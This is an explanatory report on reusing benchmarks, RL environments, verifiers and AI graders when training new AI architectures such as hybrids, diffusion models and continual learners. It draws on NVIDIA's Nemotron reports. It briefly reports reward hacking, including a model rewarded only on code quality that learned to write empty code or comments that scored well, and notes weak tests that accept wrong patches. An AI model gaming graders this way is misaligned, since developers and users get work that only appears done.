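# Reusing existing benchmarks, training environments and AI graders for a new AI architecture

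## What are these tools, and why might a new architecture inherit them?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and much of the work of building one goes into scoring that text. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also build simulated workplaces where a model can edit code or send email. They write programs that check answers by rule, and they ask other AI models to judge answers that rules can't. A model's architecture is its internal design, meaning how it stores, combines and updates information. Most of these tools date from a period when one architecture dominated, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate each part of its input to earlier parts.

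Today's dominant architecture may not stay dominant. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists technological paradigm shifts among four pathways from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, and several companies already build on other designs. Developers of these designs could perhaps reuse the existing scoring tools unchanged, since the tools score a model's outputs, not its internals. That might help a new kind of system roughly match the best models at practical work sooner. How much sooner depends partly on what the tools do during training.

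### Training, stage by stage

Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the log-probability of the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, it scores −0.69 at that position; if it gave 0.01, it scores −4.61. This scoring needs no outside judge because it uses only the text and the model's own probabilities.

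Developers use benchmarks here as a side check on what they have improved or broken. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA reports that its new model scored only 33.5 on RULER-1M, a test of very long inputs, after a round of training on software projects. Training on a further 9 billion tokens brought the score back up to 81.0.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of worked examples of good behaviour, which scoring tools help to choose. For a set of finance tasks, NVIDIA had "teacher" models solve the questions and verified their solutions. It then divided the material between fine-tuning and the last stage according to measured difficulty.

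That last stage is reinforcement learning, where the tools' scores directly guide training. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task several times. A tool gives each complete attempt, or rollout, a reward, and training makes the better-scoring rollouts more likely. NVIDIA's engineers generate 16 rollouts per task and score them with the checking program or judging model for that task.

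The step from reward to learning is short. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained the same NVIDIA model further at the data company Surge AI. They computed an "advantage" for each rollout by subtracting the mean reward of its group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass a test worth one point. The mean score is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25, and training pushes the model towards the passing rollouts. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. Mehta and Chen drop such groups.

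Developers order the steps within this stage differently. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained on many tasks at once and then on human feedback. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added a separate software-engineering stage between the two because coding rollouts take much longer to generate. For the 3.5 version, it used rule-checked and human-feedback rewards together.

### One coding task, four instruments

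Suppose a function in a software project rejects 29 February even in leap years, and a user asks for a fix. The model's task is to change the code.

The model works in an environment, a simulated setting with tasks, available actions and a scoring rule. For coding, the environment is typically a copy of a software project, frozen at one point in its history, on an isolated machine. Software called a harness connects the model to the environment. It presents the request, runs the model's commands and returns the results. Mehta and Chen's coding tasks have this form. Each pairs a real open-source project with a change request from an expert, and the harness blocks network access.

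Once the model has finished, a verifier checks the result by rule, in this case by running unit tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the change and should now pass (the function accepts 29 February 2028), while others passed before and must still pass (it accepts 3 March). In Mehta and Chen's training runs, a rollout earned its reward only if every hidden test passed. This kind of check takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute, but it covers only what the verifier's writers thought to test. A patch that accepts 29 February in every year would pass if no test tried that date in 2027. Such gaps are common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, reports that 28.5% of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, had tests that accept an incorrect patch.

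A benchmark is a set of many tasks of this kind, run under fixed conditions and scored by pass rate. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Mehta and Chen ran 635 tasks twice each. The NVIDIA model solved 86.9% before they trained it and 92.1% after. Developers rarely trust a single pass rate, so they combine benchmarks into an evaluation suite. Mehta and Chen's suite had twelve main benchmarks.

These tests don't measure whether the fix is pleasant to read. Two patches can pass the same tests even if one is three clear lines and the other is eighty tangled ones. To judge readability, developers use an AI grader, which is any model that scores answers. One kind is a reward model, which is trained to score answers using human or AI preferences. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples in which one sample was better than the other. The models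 can score code for readability, maintainability, correctness, speed, memory use and security. Paul and colleagues also argue that tests are limited because they need self-contained code that runs, and most real code depends on other software.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. NVIDIA used one to train a version of its model for chat. The reward model compared each answer with a fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4, and the engineers averaged the scores over a list of criteria. Developers can also prompt a general model to act as judge, without special training. Mehta and Chen did this for four of their five datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

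AI graders can assess more than tests can, but they are less dependable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of AI judges for code, which found that the judges approximate human preferences on average but that their verdicts shift with the choice of model, task format and prompt wording. AI graders also work poorly as the only judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a training run that rewarded code quality alone, where the model began writing empty code or comments that scored very well.

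### The argument for inheritance

Nothing in the leap-year example mentions attention. The tests run on files, and the judges in Mehta and Chen's work read only the final answer or the final state of the simulated company, never the model's reasoning. That suggests a simple argument:

1. The tools take in only text or actions, such as a patch, a command or an email.
2. A system with a new architecture can produce text or actions.
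3. So the tools can score the new system as soon as it runs.
4. So its developers skip the years that others spent building the tools.

The argument is assembled mostly from two essays that do not discuss a successor to the transformer. In *The Paradigm*, the blogger jbetker (2025) observes that many of the past decade's breakthroughs, from the Go program AlphaGo to ChatGPT, came from first learning broadly from data, then using reinforcement learning towards a goal. In this account, only two obstacles remain to a system that can do any task of interest: letting models interact with the world in enough detail, and finding robust ways to measure whether a task has been done well. Environments address the first obstacle, and verifiers and graders address the second. If the account is right, tools that overcome these obstacles for one architecture would be very useful to the next, though the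 essay does not draw that conclusion.

The claim that these tools take a lot of work to build comes from *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote for Mechanize, a company that works on training environments. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using as much computing power on reinforcement learning as leading developers then used on pretraining would, they estimated, require tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work. These figures measure the time people would need to do the tasks, not to build them. But Barnett and colleagues also say that good tests take substantial engineering, and they expected environments on this scale to need new construction methods.

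Some of these tools are already freely available. NVIDIA has published its collection of environments, NeMo Gym, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists the areas in which the company trains its models: mathematics and science, competitive coding, instruction following, software engineering, search, chat, tool use and long inputs. A laboratory with an unusual architecture could connect its model to such environments without asking permission.

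The first two statements in the argument are fairly safe for systems that work in language. The conclusion that such a system can be scored "as soon as it runs" is weaker, because some tools have further requirements that nobody wrote down, and people disagree about how many years the developers would skip. The word "score" is also ambiguous.

### Measuring and training

Developers score a system to find out how good it is or to make it better. A tool that works well for measuring a system may still work badly for training it.

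*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained three versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning to produce a target answer. One version already produced it 42.8% of the time and ended at 100%. The other two never produced it at the start or the end. The check measured all three correctly, since 0% was the right reading, but it was useless for training those two because, as the formula above shows, every advantage is zero when every rollout earns the same reward. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, describes a similar "capability cliff" in models that do not write from left to right. On hard coding tasks, their rewards from running tests fall too low to learn from.

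A grader can fail in a less obvious way, by giving nearly the same score to every answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore examines the accuracy of AI judges separately from their usefulness in training, and counts ties. If a judge gives eight answers the scores 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the scores provide no information about which of the six tied answers was best. Reward variance is the spread of a grader's scores over the answers that a given policy is likely to produce. It depends on both the grader and the policy, so a grader that separated one model's answers well may not separate another's.

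The opposite failure also happens, when a reward that is useful for training overstates performance as a measurement. For instruction-following tasks with a list of criteria, Mehta and Chen trained with the reward (c + 0.5a) / 1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets eight criteria out of ten earns 0.53 and one that meets nine earns 0.6, so the model is rewarded for partial improvement. The corresponding benchmark counts both answers as failures, which is closer to how a customer with ten requirements would judge them.

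Training on a task also makes it unreliable as a test, because the model may then pass from memory. Mehta and Chen removed every coding task that came from a project used in any of three benchmarks. Developers who inherit a set of tasks would have to divide it between training and testing in the same way, so they could not use every task for both.

### Three degrees of novelty

"New architecture" covers systems that differ from today's models to varying degrees. The smallest change alters the inside of a model that still predicts text. Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, is a hybrid of attention layers and Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size memory forward through the text. It still predicts one token after another and assigns each an ordinary log-probability. NVIDIA was able to put it through all three training stages, and Surge AI then trained it again with its own tasks and judges. That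 second round raised its pass rate from 14.8% to 27.5% on AutomationBench, a test of office work that another group built.

Diffusion language models go further and change how text is generated. They start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refine many positions at once over a series of steps. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out that diffusion is strictly a way of training and sampling, and that the underlying network can be a transformer or something else. This section still covers diffusion because it changes what the scoring tools can get from the model. Kuleshov and colleagues write that the sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carries over, but the exact probability of a finished text generally can't be computed, so developers have to estimate it.

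Such models exist as products. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes one that Google made by retraining its conventional model Gemma 4, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. It refines blocks of 256 tokens at a time. Inception released a commercial model, Mercury 3, in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms two fast conventional models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, across a range of benchmarks. Existing benchmarks could therefore be used to measure the new model from the day of its release.

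The largest departure is a continual learner, which keeps changing its own parameters during use. Most AI systems stay fixed once in use, as *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes. In a cautious version of continual learning, *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets one set of parameters in an existing language model keep changing during use, with next-token prediction still the goal. A single benchmark score describes even this system only at one moment. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) instead trains a model on 20 facts one at a time and checks along the way whether the earlier facts are still usable. It compares the result with the original model when that model has the fact in its prompt.

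Bolder projects don't build on imitation of human text. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left another company to build an AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence, whose cofounders include David Silver, wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. A system of this sort might start out knowing no English, and would then score zero on a coding benchmark at first.

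## What do the tools require of the system they score?

The argument for reusing existing tools depends on their taking in only text or actions. Unit tests and most AI graders meet this condition, but benchmarks that use the probabilities a model assigns to text do not, nor does the software that turns rewards into changes in the model. Even the tools that use only text or actions require them in a certain format and within limits of length and time, and require the system to stay the same from the first task to the last.

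The Language Model Evaluation Harness is a widely used program for running benchmarks from the research group EleutherAI. Its guide for connecting a new kind of model, *Custom Model Backend*, asks developers to supply three functions. The first generates text until it reaches a stopping point. The other two, which a system that only outputs text can't supply, return the log-probability of a given continuation after a given prompt and the log-probability of a whole document.

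### One question, scored twice

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how the harness scores a multiple-choice question by likelihood, without having the model write an answer. For example, the question might be "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The harness joins the question to each option in turn, runs the model over the joined text and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. It treats the option with the highest total as the model's choice.

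Suppose "oxygen" gets −3.0. "Carbon dioxide" gets −2.6 for its first token and −0.7 for its second, a total of −3.3, and the other two options score much lower. The harness then records "oxygen", which is wrong. The right answer scored lower partly because it is longer, and every extra token lowers the sum. The harness can also divide each total by the option's length in bytes. "Oxygen" has six bytes and gets −0.50 per byte, while "carbon dioxide" has 14 and gets −0.24, so the harness now records the right answer. This length-adjusted score is still in use. NVIDIA used it for four of the tests of its untuned models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

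The harness sends the prompt, collects the model's text, extracts an answer with a search pattern and compares it with the reference to score the same question from a written answer. A pattern that looks for the words after "the answer is" will find the answer in "The answer is carbon dioxide". It will find nothing in "They absorb CO2 through their leaves", and the harness will count an error. Biderman and colleagues warn that such patterns can favour models that phrase their answers as the task's designers expected.

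The harness's documentation page *Concepts & Architecture* shows that a user can turn a multiple-choice task into a writing task by adding one word to a command. Scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable, though, and even the layout of the prompt can change a score greatly. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on a set of easy science questions called ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4% in a layout that compares the texts of the answers and 26.5%, about chance, in one that lists the options under letters. On a harder set, Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% with the lettered layout and 56.7% with the other. A laboratory that tried only one layout on a new architecture could conclude that the system had learned nothing. Trying many takes a lot of computing time. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) reports roughly 11,000 GPU hours for evaluating models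 of just two billion parameters, most of it on a Norwegian benchmark with many prompts, question formats and ways of generating answers.

Likelihood scoring is most useful early in a model's development. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it is more common in pretraining, when models can't yet follow a question-and-answer format, and that matching written answers is standard later. Biderman and colleagues add that many commercial services don't reveal log-probabilities, which forces outside evaluators to use written answers. So a system without exact log-probabilities can still be compared with the best models, but its developers lose a way to check, with little compute, whether early versions are improving.

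### When a probability can only be estimated

A conventional model writes in one order, so the log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens, and one pass through the model gives every term. A masked diffusion model starts from blanks and can reach the same finished text through many different half-finished versions. The exact probability would have to include all of these routes, and there are far too many to compute. Kuleshov and colleagues give the usual substitute, a lower bound on the log-probability of a text x:

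L(x) = average over t and z of (1/t) · log p(x | z)

Here t is a masking rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and z is the text after each token has been masked with probability t. The model predicts the masked tokens from the rest, and log p(x | z) is the log-probability it assigns to the correct tokens. Dividing by t corrects for how many tokens were masked.

Developers estimate this average by sampling, and the number of samples varies widely. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that an accurate estimate needs at least 256 sampled points and called this "unbearably slow". *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) used 1,024 samples per option on the harness's multiple-choice tasks. At that rate, the question about plants takes 4,096 samples, while a conventional model needs at most four passes. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) used only 10 samples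 per option.

More samples don't close the gap between the bound and the true value. Suppose diffusion model A has a bound of −100 on some text and a true log-probability of −98, while model B has a bound of −103 and a true value of −95. B predicts the text better, but its bound makes it look worse. The gap usually can't be computed, and it differs between models, so Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, regard comparing bounds directly between diffusion models that are built differently as unreliable. *TUBE* (2026) adds an upper bound. If the two bounds place a diffusion model between −100 and −97, a conventional model at −96 is clearly better on that text, but one at −98 might not be.

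A low likelihood may also be a poor indicator of how well the system writes. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* points out that diffusion models that start from random tokens typically have worse likelihoods than those that start from blanks, but are better at generating text and correcting their own mistakes. Ranking fixed options gives them no chance to correct anything. Some developers avoid the problem by building a model that can also work from left to right. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks the options once with the left-to-right likelihood and once with the diffusion bound.

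Another approach is to let the diffusion model write freely and use a conventional model, often GPT-2 Large, to score how predictable the text is. This requires only text, but Pynadath and colleagues show that the score is easy to inflate. Repetitive text scores well, as does text from a model set to make safer word choices. If the distance from the reference model stays the same, a fall of 0.3 in entropy (a measure of variety) improves the score by about a quarter. In their comparison of three small diffusion models, changes of that size were enough to reverse the ranking. They recommend running each model at a range of settings and comparing the models at equal variety.

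### Different tokenizers

Exact log-probabilities can mislead too. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-byte passage a total log-probability of −500, but one cuts it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Biderman and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), such as bits per byte:

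bits per byte = −log P / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.72, but some bias remains. The harness cuts documents longer than a model's input limit into pieces, and the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little or nothing precedes them. A 4,500-token document becomes three pieces for a model limited to 2,048 tokens but stays whole for a model whose limit is long enough to fit it, which gives the second model a small advantage.

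### Rewards need less than training does

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's collection of environments, clearly separates scoring from training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes three kinds of server. An agent server runs the attempt step by step. A model server passes prompts to the model, returns its responses, and stores the tokens and their log-probabilities. A resource server checks the finished rollout and calculates the reward.

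One of these environments simulates an office with five databases, 26 tools and 690 tasks, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. The check runs the model's tool calls and compares the resulting databases with the correct ones. The check doesn't depend on how the system chose the calls, so any architecture that can produce them can earn a reward.

Learning from that reward takes more information. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the learning rule uses a ratio for every token:

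r = p_now(token) / p_before(token)

If a token's log-probability has risen from −1.2 to −1.0 since an earlier version of the model, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is about 1.22. The rule limits how much this ratio can change the model in one update. The software therefore needs the exact tokens as well as the text, because tokenizing the text again can give different tokens. NVIDIA also trains Ultra to imitate more than ten specialized "teacher" models by subtracting Ultra's log-probability for each token from the teacher's. This works only if the teacher can score the tokens Ultra produces, so in practice the teacher needs to use Ultra's tokenizer.

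Such rules require the exact log-probability of a response, which diffusion models don't provide. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses an estimate of a lower bound on that log-probability when training on human preferences. A laboratory with a diffusion model could therefore keep NeMo Gym's tasks and checks, but would have to rewrite part of the training software.

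AI graders are mostly part of the reward calculation. The grader NVIDIA trained for Nano receives the conversation so far and two candidate answers. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 and compares them on a scale from 1 to 6. It doesn't judge the model's reasoning, but NVIDIA adds a bonus for short reasoning, measured in tokens. Developers of a system that doesn't write out its reasoning would have to drop that bonus or measure effort another way.

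### Formats, limits and screens

Conversational tests need a chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. The EleutherAI harness requires three more functions to use one, and without them it can't run a test as a conversation or give the model standing instructions. Tool calls have their own formats, and when NVIDIA trained Ultra for software work, it penalized the tokens of malformed calls.

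Models can come to depend on these conventions. After one round of experimental fine-tuning, NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 Super on SWE-bench Verified under six harnesses. It solved 71.3% of the tasks under OpenHands, NVIDIA's standard harness, but 59.8% under Hermes, 53.8% under Claude Code and 48.4% under Codex. NVIDIA then repeated the experiment with a version that had first trained on more software data, 10% of it recorded attempts from many harnesses. The score under OpenHands barely changed, at 71.9%, but the score under Codex rose to 61.8%. NVIDIA varied the harnesses and interaction formats during Ultra's reinforcement learning to reduce overfitting to any one of them.

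This problem would probably be worse for a new architecture at first. Its early scores on agent tasks may reflect how well it can use the harness more than how well it can program. Training can fix this, but the problem weakens the claim that the tools can score a system properly from its first day.

Length limits exclude some systems from a test altogether. NVIDIA could not report a one-million-token result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which accepts only 128,000 tokens. It also left the Indian language Odia out of a mathematics test because the prompts exceeded the limit of its own serving software. A tokenizer can make such limits more restrictive by splitting text in some languages into many more tokens. In NVIDIA's translation data, counted with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, 118 billion tokens of English became 149 billion when translated into Hindi, while 109 billion became 320 billion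 when translated into Odia.

Early software for a new architecture is often slow, so time limits might make a system fail tasks that it could otherwise do. NVIDIA's software-engineering training for Ultra allowed 200 turns per attempt, and attempts that reached this limit or ran out of time didn't count towards learning.

Environments that work through a screen require a system to take in images and return clicks or keystrokes. Nemotron 3.5 Super began as a text-only model, and NVIDIA had to prepare an extra component and fine-tune the whole model in two stages before it could handle images, including screenshots of software. A new text-only architecture would need comparable work.

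### Systems that change during the test

Developers who score a system on a benchmark normally assume that it stays the same from task to task, so they can run the tasks in any order, or all at once on different machines. This assumption fails for a continual learner, which changes as it works. If it repairs a date function in task 12 and learns which tests failed, it may do better on a similar fault in task 40. If the order were reversed, it might do better on task 12 instead. It can also learn the benchmark itself, so a second run would partly measure memory.

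Changing the order of tasks can change a score far more than changing the learning method. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) compared methods for predicting the movement of traffic, using 24 orders of the same tasks. On one measure of error, results varied across orders by 5.8 metres for the least affected method and 8.3 metres for the most affected. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) found that different reasonable ways of dividing the same stream of data into tasks led to different conclusions about which method works best.

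Developers can get around much of this by copying the system, freezing the copy, scoring it and throwing it away. The original then never sees the test, and ordinary benchmarks work again. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, use this method to measure forgetting. They build streams of tasks from three existing benchmarks, train on one group of 50 tasks at a time, and after each group score a frozen copy on separate tasks from every group. Two of their measures are:

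- plasticity: accuracy on a group just after training on it, minus accuracy at the start
- forgetting: the fall in accuracy on that group between then and the end of the stream

In one stream of tasks, an agent must first learn to ask users for missing details. It then handles a second group of requests that include all the details, where needless questions count against it. With GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the agent's instructions, accuracy on the first group rose from 53.8% to 69.3%, then fell to 56.3% after training on the second. A single test at the end would have shown a small gain but missed the larger earlier gain and its loss.

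Measuring whether experience helps with later tasks is harder. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) argues that developers can't do this by stringing together items from standard benchmarks, because those items are meant to be independent and a strong model could do well on them without learning anything. Its tasks are new and cover six fields, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

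Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on every question, and calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it made 0.15 of the 0.60 improvement still possible. The best result in the paper is close to that, at 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt. The paper's results are averages over five runs, and the order of the tasks could differ between runs.

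The two projects seem to disagree about reusing old items because they measure different things. Independent tasks are enough to show whether new learning damages old skills, but showing that experience helps requires tasks with something in common. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reuses old tasks selectively. It filters about 30,000 collected tasks down to five streams of 100, ordered by difficulty and by how far one task's skills could help with another, and compares working through them in sequence with doing each independently. Earlier attempts were narrower. Asawa and colleagues describe SWE-Bench-CL, from 2025, as limited to coding and never tried on the leading systems.

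These benchmarks still assume that developers can save a system's state and restore it. That is simple when the system's experience is in a prompt or a file. If the system stores experience in its parameters, developers have to keep a full copy of them and reload it before each comparison. Chen and colleagues kept their model's parameters frozen. Asawa and colleagues' rules allow systems that change their own parameters, but they did not test any.

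The table lists what each tool needs. Its last column assumes a continual learner that still predicts tokens. A learner that doesn't would also lack the log-probabilities.

| Tool | Needs from the system | Hybrid model | Diffusion language model | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice scored by likelihood | Log-probability of each option | Works unchanged | Estimated bound, with many samples per option | Works on a frozen copy |
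| Perplexity | Log-probability of whole documents | Works; divide by bytes if tokenizers differ | Bounds only, risky to compare | Works on a frozen copy |
| Written-answer benchmark | Text in the expected format | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Freeze the system, or report the task order |
| Environment with a verifier | Correctly formatted actions within length and time limits | Works, but scores depend on the harness | Works, but scores depend on the harness | Also needs a reset between tasks, or a stated order |
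| AI grader | Final answer, separate from any reasoning | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Scores the system at one moment |
| Reinforcement learning software | Tokens and their log-probabilities | Works unchanged | Learning rule needs estimates | Must record which version of the system produced each token |
| Continual-learning benchmark | A state that developers can save and restore | Needs added memory | Needs added memory | Built for this purpose, but tried mainly on systems with frozen parameters |

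## Have transformer-based graders already trained other kinds of model?

Transformer-based graders have trained hybrid models, and NVIDIA has published detailed accounts of how it did this for its Nemotron 3 family. The first member, Nemotron 3 Nano, came out in December 2025 and relies mainly on Mamba layers, with attention in only six of its 52 layers. NVIDIA still trained it with the kinds of environments, verifiers and AI graders that developers use for transformers, and the grader that scored its chat answers was a transformer.

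### A transformer judging a hybrid

That grader began as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about 235 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano* explains how NVIDIA's engineers used reinforcement learning to turn it into a generative reward model. For each pair of answers, it gave two helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5, and a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The grader's own reward was:

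R = −10F − |h₁ − g₁| − |h₂ − g₂| − |r − q|

Here h₁, h₂ and r are the grader's two helpfulness scores and its ranking, and g₁, g₂ and q are the correct values from the training data. F is 1 if the grader broke the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect judgement gets a reward of 0. If the correct values are 4, 2 and 2 and the grader gives 5, 2 and 1, it is off by one point twice, so its reward is −2.

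The grader's training data combined human preferences with synthetic examples about safety. The engineers showed the grader every pair of responses in both orders so that it would not learn to favour one position. Its scores on two public tests of graders, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose steadily during training.

Nano then wrote 16 answers to each prompt for the grader to judge. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The engineers instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16. With 128 prompts in each training step, the grader made 2,048 comparisons per step instead of 15,360.

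An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. If the grader gives both answers in a comparison the same score, the ranking r breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 − r and the second gains r − 3.5, so two answers that both score 4, with a ranking of 2, end up with 5.5 and 2.5. Comparing answers in a circle saves a lot of computing, but it makes rewards depend partly on luck, because an answer worth 4 gets a higher reward beside slightly weaker answers than beside slightly stronger ones.

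The grader read only the final answers, but training on these rewards also made Nano write much longer reasoning before them. DeepSeek had seen similar growth when it trained R1, a transformer, so this effect of reinforcement learning was not unique to the hybrid. NVIDIA's bonuses for brevity then made Nano about 30% less wordy without reducing its accuracy.

### Nano's environments

Besides using the chat grader, NVIDIA trained Nano with reinforcement learning on nine kinds of task, most of which verifiers could check.

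| Environment | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 121,000 | Verifier compares the answer with a known one |
| Competitive coding | 22,000 | Verifier runs up to 50 unit tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 135,000 | Verifier checks the chosen option |
| Structured output | 9,000 | Verifier checks the format but not the content |
| Instructions with checkable rules | 46,000 | Verifier checks each rule |
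| Subtle instructions in long conversations | 3,000 | AI grader |
| Questions about long documents | 12,000 | AI grader, another version of Qwen3-235B |
| Office work | 690 | Verifier compares databases |
| Banking customer service | About 1,000 | Verifier compares databases |

AI graders scored about 15,000 of these roughly 350,000 tasks, or 4%. The AI-graded tasks may have made up a different share of the training, because NVIDIA fixed the proportion of each subject in every batch.

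Much of this material was reused, and none of it needed redesigning for Mamba layers. The mathematics problems came from two collections published by other groups, and the office environment was adapted from an outside project that NVIDIA had already used for its previous small model.

The engineers did have to find out how hard each task was for the new model. They ran the fine-tuned version of Nano on all the tasks and dropped those it always passed. They then started training mostly on tasks it usually passed and moved gradually towards those it usually failed. When progress stalled, they measured the difficulty again with the improved model and reordered the tasks. When they compared this method with random ordering, the random order favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones well. Difficulty ratings from an older model might therefore be a poor guide for a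 new architecture, even if the tasks can be reused.

Training Nano on one environment at a time often damaged its other abilities beyond recovery, while training on all the environments together brought stable gains. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that joint training was also less prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. A laboratory might therefore get worse results from borrowing a few environments than from borrowing a whole collection.

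A hybrid can also make more attempts in existing training environments with the same amount of computing. Much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating attempts, and Nano generates text up to 3.3 times as fast as a Qwen3 transformer of similar size.

### Wins and losses

NVIDIA compared the finished Nano with two transformers, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It used their developers' published scores where it could, and otherwise took scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis or ran the tests itself.

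| Test | Nano | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 38.76 | 22.00 | 34.00 |
| Competitive coding (LiveCodeBench) | 68.25 | 66.00 | 61.00 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 71.51 | 51.00 | 65.00 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard-V2) | 67.65 | 57.80 | 48.55 |
| Mathematics without tools (AIME25) | 89.06 | 85.00 | 91.70 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.30 | 80.90 | 75.00 |
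| Long conversations (Multi-Challenge) | 38.45 | 44.75 | 33.75 |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 35.85 | 59.00 | 34.00 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMLU-ProX) | 59.50 | 77.60 | 69.10 |

Nano scored best in nine of the 22 results, including averages, listed for it and both rivals. These scores don't support the claim in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that the model surpasses both rivals in all categories.

The chat result is the most relevant to the transformer grader. GPT-4.1 judged that test, so Nano had not just learned to score well with the Qwen-based grader, though the two judges may share some preferences. Nano did worse in the two areas where AI graders had scored the training tasks in the table of environments, trailing Qwen3 on long conversations and falling far behind it on long documents. But those environments were small, and the gap could have many other causes.

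Comparisons between finished models can't isolate what the graders contributed, because the models also differ in their earlier training. Before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, Nano scored 82.88 on a mathematics test called MATH, against 61.14 for the untuned Qwen3 model. NVIDIA ran a more useful experiment that compared two versions of Nano. One version went through the fine-tuning data about three times and then had a fairly short period of reinforcement learning. It matched or beat the other version, which had been through the data about five times, in every area tested. The hybrid therefore learned something from the environments that it did not learn from more passes through the fine-tuning data.

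### Super: more environments, the same starting grader

Nemotron 3 Super followed in March 2026. It has about 121 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Nano. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes training on 21 environments and 37 datasets, many of which NVIDIA had already used for Nano. NVIDIA kept the mathematics problems and the long-document environment the same. It kept Nano's science questions and added harder ones, and did much the same for coding, instruction following and tool use. It also added Reasoning Gym, an outside collection of reasoning tasks.

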